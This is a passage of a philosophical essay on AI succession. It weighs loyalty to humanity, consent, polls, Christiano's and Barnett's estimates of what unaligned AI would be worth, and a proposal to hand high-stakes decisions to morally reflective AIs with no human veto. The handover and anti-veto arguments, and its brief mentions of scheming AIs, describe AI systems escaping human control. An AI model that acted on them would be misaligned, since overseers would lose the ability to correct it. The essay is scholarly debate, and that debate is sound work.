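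The third step is doubtful too. As *Homo erectus* gave rise to later humans, parents raised children much like themselves for tens of thousands of generations, and no generation displaced the one before it. The AI researcher Nina Panickssery contrasts this with a story in which chimpanzees farm llamas for meat. The llamas become very clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. Successors that people build in a laboratory seem more like the llamas. The closest real case is probably the Neanderthals, whom our species displaced. If a Neanderthal family had tried to keep our ancestors out of its valley, hardly anyone would call that bigotry.

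A defender of the argument could drop the claim that humans have a duty to make way for AI and claim only that they have a duty not to obstruct it. Hominins who killed babies for having unusually large brains would clearly have done wrong. But the killing would have been wrong because of what it did to the babies, whereas a decision not to build an AI has no victim. Opponents of successionism should admit that destroying existing conscious AIs would be much more like killing the babies.

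The best rejoinder is that almost nothing we value would exist if every species had been entitled and able to block its successors, which makes such an entitlement seem suspicious. This does suggest that earlier hominins would have had some reason to let us evolve, if they could have known what our lives would be like. People today may similarly have some reason to create AI minds that would have wonderful lives, perhaps one strong enough to justify real sacrifices of money and space. But hominins who welcomed us for that reason could still have asked to continue existing, and they would have been entitled to good evidence about us first.

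### Loyalty without superiority

The British philosopher Bernard Williams defends loyalty to humanity in "The Human Prejudice", a lecture published in 2006, after his death. He thinks the universe has no point of view from which anything, including humanity, is important. This is a good answer to Richard Sutton, who, Landymore reports, said that human extinction might be acceptable if we were "holding the universe back". If Williams is right, we can't hold the universe back, because it has no goal.

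Singer is harder to answer because he doesn't appeal to the cosmos and asks only that we give similar interests equal weight. Bernard Williams replies that "she's a human being" is an ordinary reason for helping someone, and isn't shorthand for a claim that humans are cleverer or better. Racists usually do rely on such claims about their own race, and the claims are false. Williams then imagines wise, well-meaning aliens who study us fairly and decide that the world would be better without us. He thinks "Which side are you on?" is the question to ask the humans who agree with them.

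Loyalty to a group needs limits, because gangs appeal to it too. A Welsh speaker can want Welsh to survive, and teach it to her children for that reason, without thinking it is better than English. Her loyalty would become a prejudice if she refused to help an injured man because he spoke only English. Similarly, loyalty to humanity can justify raising human children and declining to build AI successors, but not cruelty to conscious machines.

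Panickssery concedes that it would be hard to justify a theory on which only biological humans have value. But she prefers her own kind as she prefers her own relatives, and she would never kill or sterilise her relatives to replace them with smarter, kinder and happier people. She doesn't expect strangers to prefer her family to theirs, but hopes people can agree that everyone may prefer their own. She would also accept gradual change, as long as each generation endorsed the next.

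Panickssery says the preference for humanity to continue is hardwired, but that doesn't justify it, since the desire for revenge may be hardwired too. A better defence is that we don't love people for having the best qualities. If you learned that your friend was made of silicon, you would still care about her, and you would also refuse to swap her for somebody funnier. The example makes what someone is made of seem irrelevant, but it also suggests that people aren't interchangeable.

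The political philosopher G. A. Cohen gives a reason to preserve humanity that doesn't depend on being human. In "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011), he argues that we have reason to keep something valuable even when we could replace it with something better. Someone who would trade any painting for a slightly finer one cares about the amount of beauty in his collection, but not about the paintings themselves. Cohen, a lifelong socialist, didn't think this was a reason to preserve injustice.

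*Alignment and succession* describes a similar case, a designed forest with trees that are easy to climb, glowing mushrooms to light the paths, no ticks, and bears that never attack. One can find this forest delightful and still not want it to replace every natural forest. Humanity, with its cities, languages and families, is also an existing thing of value, and an alien or an AI could recognise that as well as we can. Shiller's small remnant of humans would preserve the species but lose most of what Cohen's argument gives us reason to keep.

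A large enough improvement could outweigh Cohen's reason. The same reason would protect valuable AIs once they existed, so people couldn't consistently use it to defend humanity and then scrap conscious machines whenever a better model came out.

### What an impartial judge would count

Even someone who felt no loyalty to humanity would have strong reasons to oppose a violent replacement. The eight billion people alive can expect about 45 more years each on average, so killing them would destroy roughly 350 billion years of life. It would also end their plans, such as raising a child or finishing a book, and hardly any of them would have agreed to it. Singer's principle requires an impartial judge to count all of this. In *Practical Ethics* (1979), Singer argued that beings who are aware of their own future aren't replaceable, so creating a new happy person doesn't make up for killing someone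 who wants to go on living.

We can check an objection for prejudice by swapping the parties. Suppose conscious AIs had lived on Mars for a thousand years, and humans proposed to kill them and settle a larger number of happier humans there. The AIs could object for the same reasons we would, so an objection on those grounds protects whichever side is already alive and isn't a bias towards *Homo sapiens*.

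Someone who considers only total well-being could still favour killing everyone if trillions of blissful successors would replace them. But the same reasoning would justify a government in killing its citizens and replacing them with happier ones. Most people conclude that individuals have rights that limit what anyone may do to them to increase total well-being.

If people freely stopped having children and AI succeeded them, no one's rights would be violated. Objections to that outcome would have to rest on loyalty or on Cohen's claim that we have reason to keep what is valuable, and they would be weaker than the objection to murder.

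### Who could decide?

Any adult may choose to have no children, or to upload their mind if that becomes possible, but nobody may make that choice for everyone else. A company has no authority over people who never dealt with it. A government has authority only over its own country, and even there a majority can't rightfully vote to have a minority killed.

A handover to AI is a harder case, because nobody has to die and majorities do change how their countries are governed. But people who lose a vote can normally try again at the next election. A permanent handover would take that chance away from them, from children too young to vote and from everyone born later. John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that freedom doesn't include the freedom to sell oneself into slavery. Voters who approved a permanent handover would be giving away other people's freedom as well as their own.

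Teslo quotes Scott Alexander's condition for a handover, which is that people first determine "to our own satisfaction" that the AI is fully aligned. "Our" could mean a few researchers or the whole human race. Alexander might reply that refusing a handover also imposes something on people, such as those who die of a disease that an AI government would have cured. That is a strong reason to use AI for medical research, which people can do without giving it permanent power.

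Public opinion can't show whether wanting humanity to continue is a prejudice, since majorities have often been prejudiced, but it is relevant to whether people consent to being replaced by AI. Pollsters mostly ask about danger, trust and control, so there is little direct evidence of what people think about replacement. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, which covers five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, found that people see preventing extinction as a priority for society. But people asked about extinction may picture an empty planet, and some might feel differently if humanity left conscious successors.

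The evidence on control is clearer. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten US adults think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half say the same about promoting innovation. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adults how much they trust AI to make ethical decisions, and 23% answered a great deal or a fair amount, while 64% answered not much or not at all.

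A poll question about medical scans bears on the argument that AI should decide because it decides better. In March Quinnipiac University asked people whom they would want to read their scans if AI had been proven more accurate than humans. 3% chose AI alone, 14% chose a human alone and 81% wanted both. Some respondents may have doubted the proof or assumed that two readers would catch more mistakes than one, but few were ready to remove the human even from a narrow task where AI was assumed to be more accurate.

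The strongest evidence of support for handover comes from young voters. Rasmussen Reports' *(POLL) 41% of young voters say they'd give AI government power* (2025) describes a survey of likely US voters aged 18 to 39, conducted with a centre at the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank. In the survey, 41% favoured taking power from most human lawmakers and letting an advanced AI control most public policy decisions, including 21% who were strongly in favour, and 49% were against.

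That is far more support than the other polls suggest. One likely reason is that the question compared AI with politicians, whom many Americans distrust, while the question about scans compared it with doctors. The proposal also left some power with human lawmakers, and people who liked it as a reform might not accept it as a permanent arrangement. Even if they did, Americans of all ages make up only about 4% of the people a worldwide handover would affect.

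## When would an unaligned AI civilisation be worth having?

An unaligned AI is one that isn't trying to do what its builders want. It isn't necessarily bad or worthless, and a civilisation of such AIs might do things with the universe that people would be glad about. How good that future would be is a separate question from whether anyone may impose it on people who never agreed to it.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, addressed this question in his 2018 essay "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?" He spends most of his time on aligned AI and treats a worthwhile unaligned successor as a plan B. He guessed that unaligned AI would recover about 25% of the value that people would lose by failing at alignment, though he thought further reflection could lower the figure to zero or raise it above 90%. His best guess was that the most important question in moral philosophy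 is which AIs would make good successors.

### Having interests and having good aims

Christiano distinguishes between an AI being a moral patient, so that its suffering counts, and an AI having aims that people should be glad to see fulfilled. A prisoner who longs to start a massacre has only the first property. It would be wrong to torture him, but nobody should help him get what he wants. An AI that felt nothing but wanted to cure every disease in the galaxy would have only the second. Christiano thinks the aims matter more for the distant future, because a powerful AI's aims would determine what happens to everyone else.

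He worries that compassionate people will confuse the two. In an interview later that year, 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, he describes how this could happen. Developers can train AIs to be likeable, so people may be surrounded by systems that "want random garbage" but plead eloquently for their rights. Taking resources away from them would look cruel, and the public might worry more about bigotry than about what the AIs would do with power. Christiano agrees that AIs like these may well deserve moral consideration, which makes the problem hard. He wants people to work out the answer before the question becomes a political fight.

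The distinction is a good one, and it weakens Larry Page's reported view that all will be well if nobody enslaves digital minds. We can treat a mind decently by not hurting it, and perhaps by letting it run its own life, without giving it a galaxy. Nobody thinks they owe that much to another human being.

### Companies, children and the golden rule

Many people think of AIs as our children, so they expect them to have interesting aims, such as making their own strange kind of art as they spread through the universe. Christiano thinks it would be just as accurate to think of AIs as companies. An automated PepsiCo could also spread through the universe, maximising its own strange kind of profit long after its customers were gone, and it isn't obvious that this would be worth anything.

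Christiano doesn't claim that either comparison is close. But people build both companies and AI systems to do a job, and competition weeds out the ones that do it badly. If anything, the comparison with companies makes AI look better than it should, because companies are made up of people, who bring some of their own decency to work, and an automated company might have no such people.

He takes the golden rule more seriously than the family analogy. He finds it compelling that we should treat others as we would want to be treated in their position, even if they can never repay us. Suppose you had to choose a policy before learning whether you would be a human or an AI. If the same kind of process had produced both, you'd be as likely to have the AIs' values as the humans', so you'd have little reason to favour either side. A good "cosmic citizen" might then prefer to hand the world to an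 alien mind rather than run a large risk of leaving it empty.

The argument depends on how similar the processes are. Training a network to predict text and please customers isn't much like a few billion years of evolution, and Christiano says he would find the argument extremely compelling only if the AI came from exactly the same range of possible civilisations as we do. So he describes an AI that would:

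1. Simulate a planet like Earth, and restart the simulation until evolution produces an intelligent species with a civilisation.
2. Wait until that civilisation is slightly less advanced than ours.
3. Show its people the real world and hand them "the keys".

These aliens would be unaligned AIs, since they run on a computer and nobody has given them human aims. They might think a thousand times as fast as we do, and an ecological disaster on Earth wouldn't harm them. They would also find it easier to build AI safely, because their digital minds could keep up with it. Anyone who would rather hand the future to them than accept a sizeable risk of extinction has admitted that a successor can be good without being aligned with humans.

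A civilisation that handed its world to any stranger would be easy to exploit. Christiano would therefore hand over only to simulated civilisations that would make the same offer to others. If a thousand civilisations on a thousand planets all did this, each planet would end up with another civilisation's values, but the overall mix of values would be the same, and nobody would have risked building an AI that no one wanted.

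The scheme has serious problems. A simulated civilisation has less computing power than the machine it runs on, so it couldn't run an equally detailed simulation of anyone else, and we would have to guess what it would do if it could. Rerunning evolution would also mean hundreds of millions of years of animals being eaten alive and dying of parasites. If simulated animals can feel, that would be a catastrophe before we had even handed over control. Christiano doesn't expect anybody to try it. The thought experiment makes it plausible that some unaligned AIs would be good successors, but it gives no reason to think that AI companies are building one.

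### The choice in numbers

Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than take a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If a good human-led future has a value of 1, an empty future has a value of 0, and the chance of extinction is *p*, the gamble is worth 1 − *p* on average. Handing over is better only if the successor's future is worth more than that, which means more than 0.9 when the risk of extinction is 10%, but only more than 0.4 when it is 60%.

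A future is worth 0.4 to you if you would be equally happy with a lottery that gave a 40% chance of the good human-led future and a 60% chance of the empty one. If unaligned AI is worth 0.25, as Christiano guessed, people should hand the future to it only when the risk of extinction is otherwise above 75%. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he considers a value of 0.5 and points out that a loss half as bad as extinction would still be well worth preventing.

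An empty future is worth 0 only if the stars would otherwise go unused. Other civilisations might eventually arrive and do something good with them. If that would be worth *a*, the gamble is worth 1 − *p*(1 − *a*), so an unaligned AI civilisation would have to be worth more than before to be the better choice.

| Risk of extinction | Bar if nobody else would use the resources | Bar if others would use them half as well as we would |
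|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.55 |

On the assumptions in the last column, an AI that spread across the galaxy and created nothing of value would be worse than extinction, because it would use up what others could have enjoyed. If the others were cruel, *a* would be negative and the bar would be lower. If we are alone, as Kurzweil believes, the middle column applies.

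This simple model leaves out a lot, including the eight billion people already alive, whose deaths would count heavily whatever came afterwards. It also leaves out the option of waiting, which people often have. If ten more years of alignment research would cut the risk of extinction from 60% to 20%, the bar for handing over would rise from 0.4 to 0.8. Since a handover is much harder to undo than a delay, people would have reason to keep working on alignment if a successor only just cleared today's bar.

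### Barnett's case for unaligned AI

Christiano's 25% may be far too low. Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, argues that unaligned AIs might be worth about as much as aligned ones to a total utilitarian, who thinks the best future is the one with the most total well-being, whoever has it. Because a total utilitarian has no special attachment to human preferences, alignment makes the long-run future better by that standard only if aligned AIs are more likely than unaligned ones to be conscious or to fill the universe with beings whose lives go well.

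Barnett sees little reason to expect either. Octopuses and humans are probably both conscious, though their last common ancestor was a very primitive worm, so consciousness seems to arise fairly easily. Several leading theories also allow for it in machines. Even an AI with a silly aim might enjoy pursuing it. A man's longing for a luxury watch is no nobler than an AI's longing for a paperclip, but we still count his satisfaction as good.

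Few humans have much interest in filling the universe with happy beings. People are having fewer children, and they breed other conscious creatures mainly for food. Most would rather leave wild nature alone than reduce the suffering in it. Barnett expects people with aligned AIs to spend their new wealth mostly on themselves and their families. He doubts that unaligned AIs would have random aims, because AIs that learn from human writing will probably share many of our moral concepts. Such AIs might even be more utilitarian than we are.

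The best replies came in the comments under Barnett's post, where Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that most of the future's value will come from whoever sets out to create it. Suppose a civilisation uses 99% of its computing power for ordinary business, which happens to produce one unit of well-being per computer. It uses the other 1% to deliberately create the best possible lives, at 1,000 units per computer. That 1% then produces 10 of every 11 units. If this is roughly right, it matters very little that most humans are selfish, and much more whether humans or AIs would have more of the few who care about creating value. Greenblatt expects thoughtful humans to end up closer to his own values than AIs would.

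Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, illustrated the point with a toy model. Suppose one could build a million sets of values from human moral concepts, and humanity holds a thousand of them, including utilitarianism. An aligned AI would give utilitarianism a weight of one in a thousand. An unaligned AI, with values drawn at random from the million, would on average give it one in a million. Anyone who already has some values should therefore expect to lose by replacing them with a random draw.

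The direction of this result is convincing, but its size depends on assuming a random draw. If there were an even chance that training on human writing would give the AI values from humanity's own thousand, it would on average give utilitarianism a weight of about one in 2,000, so the aligned AI would be only twice as good.

Barnett answers that each human generation also develops new values. Hardly anybody was a utilitarian 500 years ago, so someone who worries about AI values should worry about their grandchildren's values too. Shah replies that he has much more in common with future humans than with unaligned AIs. That seems right, since future humans will still have bodies and childhoods and fear pain. But this is a difference of degree, and a utilitarian who found a machine more devoted to everyone's welfare than most people are would have to take it seriously as a successor.

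Barnett still thinks alignment is clearly good for the people now alive. He is more doubtful about long pauses, because they would delay cures and wealth. He cites a model by the economist Chad Jones in which a one-in-three chance of extinction can be worth taking if each doubling of income is worth as much to people as the last. If extra income matters less than that, the acceptable risk is far lower, unless AI also makes people live much longer. Such a gamble might suit someone who cares only about people alive today, but it would be a terrible one for anyone who also cares whether future generations exist.

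### How fragile is value?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that AI could destroy humanity, thinks nearly every unaligned AI would be worth close to nothing. In "Value is Fragile" (2009), he writes that a future without detailed inheritance from human morals will contain "almost nothing of worth". He argues that human values have many parts, and that leaving out just one can ruin the result. A mind with all of our values except boredom might find the single best experience and replay it over and over. A mind that lacked only concern for subjective experience would go on making real discoveries, but nobody would be there to enjoy them.

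One can hold this view without the attachment to humanity that Page called speciesism. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, answers the charge of speciesism in "Cosmopolitan values don't come free" (2023). He would count it as a win if strange artificial minds filled the future and had fun in ways he could barely understand, but he doesn't expect that to happen. Humans came to want a universe full of varied, happy minds through their own odd history, and an AI won't want the same unless something gives it that wish. Soares could therefore agree with Christiano about which futures are good and still disagree with him about which are likely.

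Yudkowsky's examples are persuasive about a single mind that pursues one set of aims to the limit everywhere, but less so about a civilisation of many AIs with different aims, where some might value what others had left out. He also wrote before language models existed. An AI trained on human novels, letters and arguments has at least been exposed to the idea of boredom, so Barnett is right to doubt that its aims would be as arbitrary as making paperclips.

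But an AI can pick up an idea without caring about it, and training doesn't reliably produce the aims it rewards. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for leaving descendants, and it produced people who enjoy sex and use contraception. Nobody could have predicted from the reward alone which desires people would end up with. An unaligned AI civilisation could therefore be worth anything from close to nothing to perhaps more than a human-led future, and people would need a way to tell good successors from bad ones.

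### What to look for in a successor

Consciousness is the most obvious requirement, and one of the two that Faggella demands. But Andreas Mogensen, a moral philosopher interviewed by 80,000 Hours, has questioned whether moral standing requires it. It is also hard to tell whether an AI system is conscious. Researchers can compare the system's design with what each theory of consciousness requires, but the theories conflict. Asking the system doesn't resolve this, because a system trained on human writing will talk about feelings whether or not it has any.

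A conscious civilisation could still be dull or miserable, so its members would also need to have good experiences. Even people who accept this disagree about how good a life must be before it improves the world. Suppose a billion minds each have a well-being of 5, on a scale where 0 is neutral and 100 is wonderful. Someone who adds up well-being counts 5 billion units of good. But on a "critical level" view, a new life makes things better only if its well-being is above a certain level. If that level is 10, each of these lives counts as −5, and the population is worse than no population at all. Checking beforehand whether the lives would be good enough would be even harder than checking for consciousness, because we would have to know both whether the experiences were pleasant and how strong they were.

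Little suffering should be a separate condition because a successor could be worse than having no successor at all. No risk of extinction, however high, would justify handing over to an AI that filled space with misery. Even an indifferent AI might do this. Pain evolved as a way of controlling behaviour, and the AI might build huge numbers of workers that feel something similar if that made them work better. A commenter on Barnett's post suggests that very clever minds could do without pain, because they can foresee damage, but might still find fear and stress useful. Almost everyone agrees that suffering is bad, but people disagree about how much happiness could make up for it. Testers could find out whether an AI avoids harming other minds when doing so puts it at a disadvantage, though they couldn't test the workers it might build a thousand years later.

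Yudkowsky's bored universe is an argument for variety. Many people feel that a galaxy containing one perfect afternoon, repeated a trillion times, would be a waste. A strict hedonist would disagree, since each repetition feels as good as the first. Variety is the easiest of these traits to observe, because researchers can give an AI free time and see whether it keeps finding new things to do or starts repeating itself. A few months of inventiveness would be weak evidence about the next million years, but early repetition would be a bad sign.

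Cooperation is the main criterion in Christiano's musical chairs, which selects civilisations that would treat others as they would like to be treated. Cooperation would also reduce what AIs waste on fighting one another. Experimenters can easily test for it by letting AIs bargain, trade and break promises, although an AI that knows about the test has a reason to behave well. But as with Moravec's Exes, AIs that cooperate with their equals might not protect anyone too weak to help or harm them.

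Care for surviving humans would fill that gap, at least for us. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* reprints an exchange in which Christiano and Soares argue about how likely such care is. Christiano thinks humans care a little about what weaker creatures want, and would devote much more than a millionth of their resources to it. An AI with only that much kindness could easily spare us, since leaving the Earth alone would use so little of its resources. Soares doubts that slight kindness would take the right form. An AI that slightly preferred contented humans might replace us with something easier to please.

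The way people treat cows supports both positions. People care about cows a little and don't usually kill them for no reason, yet farmers kill hundreds of millions of them every year. Tests can show whether an AI is considerate while people are still in charge, but this would matter most once they no longer are. And an AI that spared the Earth might still do nothing worthwhile with everything else, so being considerate protects us without making the rest of the future good.

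### Handing over to AIs that reflect

An AI might start with poor values and improve them. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that a civilisation's early moral mistakes needn't matter much if it keeps thinking about them in the right way. Moral reflection could be worth more than any other trait on the list, because it might lead to the others.

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, builds a whole plan on this idea. The author, a pseudonymous philosophy blogger, wrote it in June 2026 as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought. It proposes giving AIs most high-stakes decisions, but only after they meet six conditions:

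- **Alignment:** strong evidence that they aren't scheming, from friendly behaviour when misbehaving would have been possible, or from a detailed understanding of how they work inside.
- **Philosophical aptitude:** a real interest in moral truth, and skill in finding it.
- **No lock-in:** a willingness to change their values for good reasons.
- **Coherence:** stable aims that don't shift from one conversation to the next.
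- **Intelligence:** enough ability for whatever decisions people give them.
- **Testing:** a record of good low-stakes decisions, such as running a company, and then a period in which people make the big decisions in consultation with them.

These AIs would be aligned when they took over, but they could later reach conclusions that most people reject. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that would often be an improvement. Nearly every past society did things that now seem monstrous, and it would be suspicious if ours were an exception. People also tend to ignore moral arguments that demand sacrifices from them. If a superintelligence told us that the suffering of wild animals was an emergency, most people would probably dismiss it. Bentham's Bulldog therefore rejects a human veto over AI decisions, comparing it to letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen at chess.

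Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future run on a fair compromise between moral theories would have less than a tenth of the value of an ideal one, and that a future nobody steered by moral aims, which the author expects from humans, would have less than a tenth of the compromise's value. On the earlier scale, if the human-led future is worth 1, the compromise is worth more than 10 and the ideal more than 100. Even a 5% chance of the ideal would then be worth more than 5, so handing over to AI would be better than a human-led future with no risk.

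That conclusion depends almost entirely on the guesses. If the author is wrong about humans, who would also have AI advisers and plenty of time, most of the advantage disappears. Humanity eventually abolished legal slavery almost everywhere, even though this cost powerful people a lot of money. If a reflective AI could reach an ideal future, a small error in its reasoning could presumably lead to a terrible one on the same scale.

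The tests are the hardest part. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AIs are better than the best humans, and designing benchmarks for philosophical skill. Philosophers can spot a bad argument, but they disagree about population ethics, so they have no agreed answers to the questions on which Bentham's Bulldog says nearly all the value depends. In chess, a beginner can tell that Carlsen is better because everyone agrees on who won each game. An AI could also argue superbly about ethics and not act on its conclusions, as Bentham's Bulldog complains that people do.

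One of the plan's safeguards is to hand over only when the leading AIs from different companies agree. If three AIs each had an independent 10% chance of being badly wrong, the chance of all three being wrong would be one in a thousand. But if they had learned the same mistake from the same writing, the chance would still be 10%. Bentham's Bulldog also wants an early handover to be reversible through some legal process, like a constitutional convention. That would work only while the AIs were willing to obey that process.

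A compromise in the proposal is more attractive. Humans would keep the solar system and a generous share of resources, and the AIs would decide what to do with the rest of the universe. The AIs would give up almost nothing, and most people aren't planning to use other galaxies. The compromise wouldn't satisfy anyone who thinks humanity should decide what happens there. But it would make the handover much less dangerous for people alive at the time, provided the AIs kept to the agreement.

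### Would these traits survive competition?

A successor could pass every test on the day of the handover and still change afterwards. If AIs copy and redesign themselves and compete for resources, any trait that slows them down, which could include consciousness or kindness, will become rarer.

Verdon isn't worried, since he expects conscious machines to outcompete unconscious "zombies" without anyone's help. This is somewhat plausible, because consciousness seems to have evolved more than once, which suggests that it's useful, or at least comes along with something useful. People can drive a familiar road while thinking about something else, but they need their full attention when a child runs out in front of the car. Perhaps any mind that deals well with surprises has to be conscious.

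Evolution, however, could work only with living cells. Feathers helped birds fly, but aeroplanes fly faster without them. Similarly, consciousness may have been the most efficient way to get flexible behaviour from neurons, while chips may allow a more efficient way that doesn't require it. Skills that people practise also tend to become less conscious as they get faster, which suggests that a civilisation of expert AIs might have little conscious experience.

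The philosopher Nick Bostrom worries about the opposite outcome. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), he imagines a world where digital minds can buy separate modules for tasks such as arithmetic or planning. Minds become more efficient as they replace more of themselves with these modules, and eventually the economy may consist of modules trading with one another, with no complete minds left. Play, art and idle conversation would also disappear if they stopped being economically useful. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he uses the phrase "a Disneyland without children" for a society like this, which is full of technological marvels but has nobody there to enjoy them.

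Neither side has shown that it's right, because nobody knows how much consciousness would slow an AI's growth. But even a small difference in growth would eventually leave conscious AIs with a tiny share of all resources. Suppose conscious and unconscious AIs start with equal resources, and the conscious ones' resources grow by 10% a year and the others' by 11%. After a century the conscious AIs would still hold 29% of the total, but after a thousand years they would hold about one part in 8,500.

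Barnett expects the same pressure to operate even in a world of aligned AIs. Cost will mostly decide whether the workers are conscious, he thinks, because customers will care about the product. If so, alignment alone wouldn't ensure that consciousness survives, but it would at least leave someone in charge who might care enough to pay extra for conscious workers, as some shoppers now do for eggs from free-range hens.

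Competition would affect the other traits differently. It would probably favour cooperation among equals, since AIs that could trust one another would waste less. Variety might do well where there were many different ways to survive. Moral reflection looks more vulnerable, because an AI that acted on a moral conclusion against its own interests would lose ground to one that didn't. A willingness to spare humanity could survive competition surprisingly well, because it would take so few resources. If it lowered a civilisation's annual growth rate of 10% by a billionth of that rate, the civilisation would still be more than nine-tenths the size of its rivals after a billion years.

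The damage from competition also depends on how secure property is. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that if everyone's possessions were really secure, people could ignore the race to build AI and take their time. Conscious AIs with secure property could likewise get richer every year even as their share of the economy shrank to one part in 8,500. But most of the universe's resources don't belong to anyone yet, and the fastest expanders would reach them first. If unconscious AIs could also take what others already had, the conscious ones might not survive.

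Bostrom's remedy is a singleton, his term for a single top-level authority that could set rules for everyone, for example by taxing the most efficient zombies to support minds that enjoy their lives. A worldwide treaty with real powers might be enough, so the authority needn't be a tyrant, but it would still be the kind of central control that Verdon opposes. An authority strong enough to hold off natural selection for a billion years could also preserve its own moral mistakes for that long, unless it remained willing to admit them.
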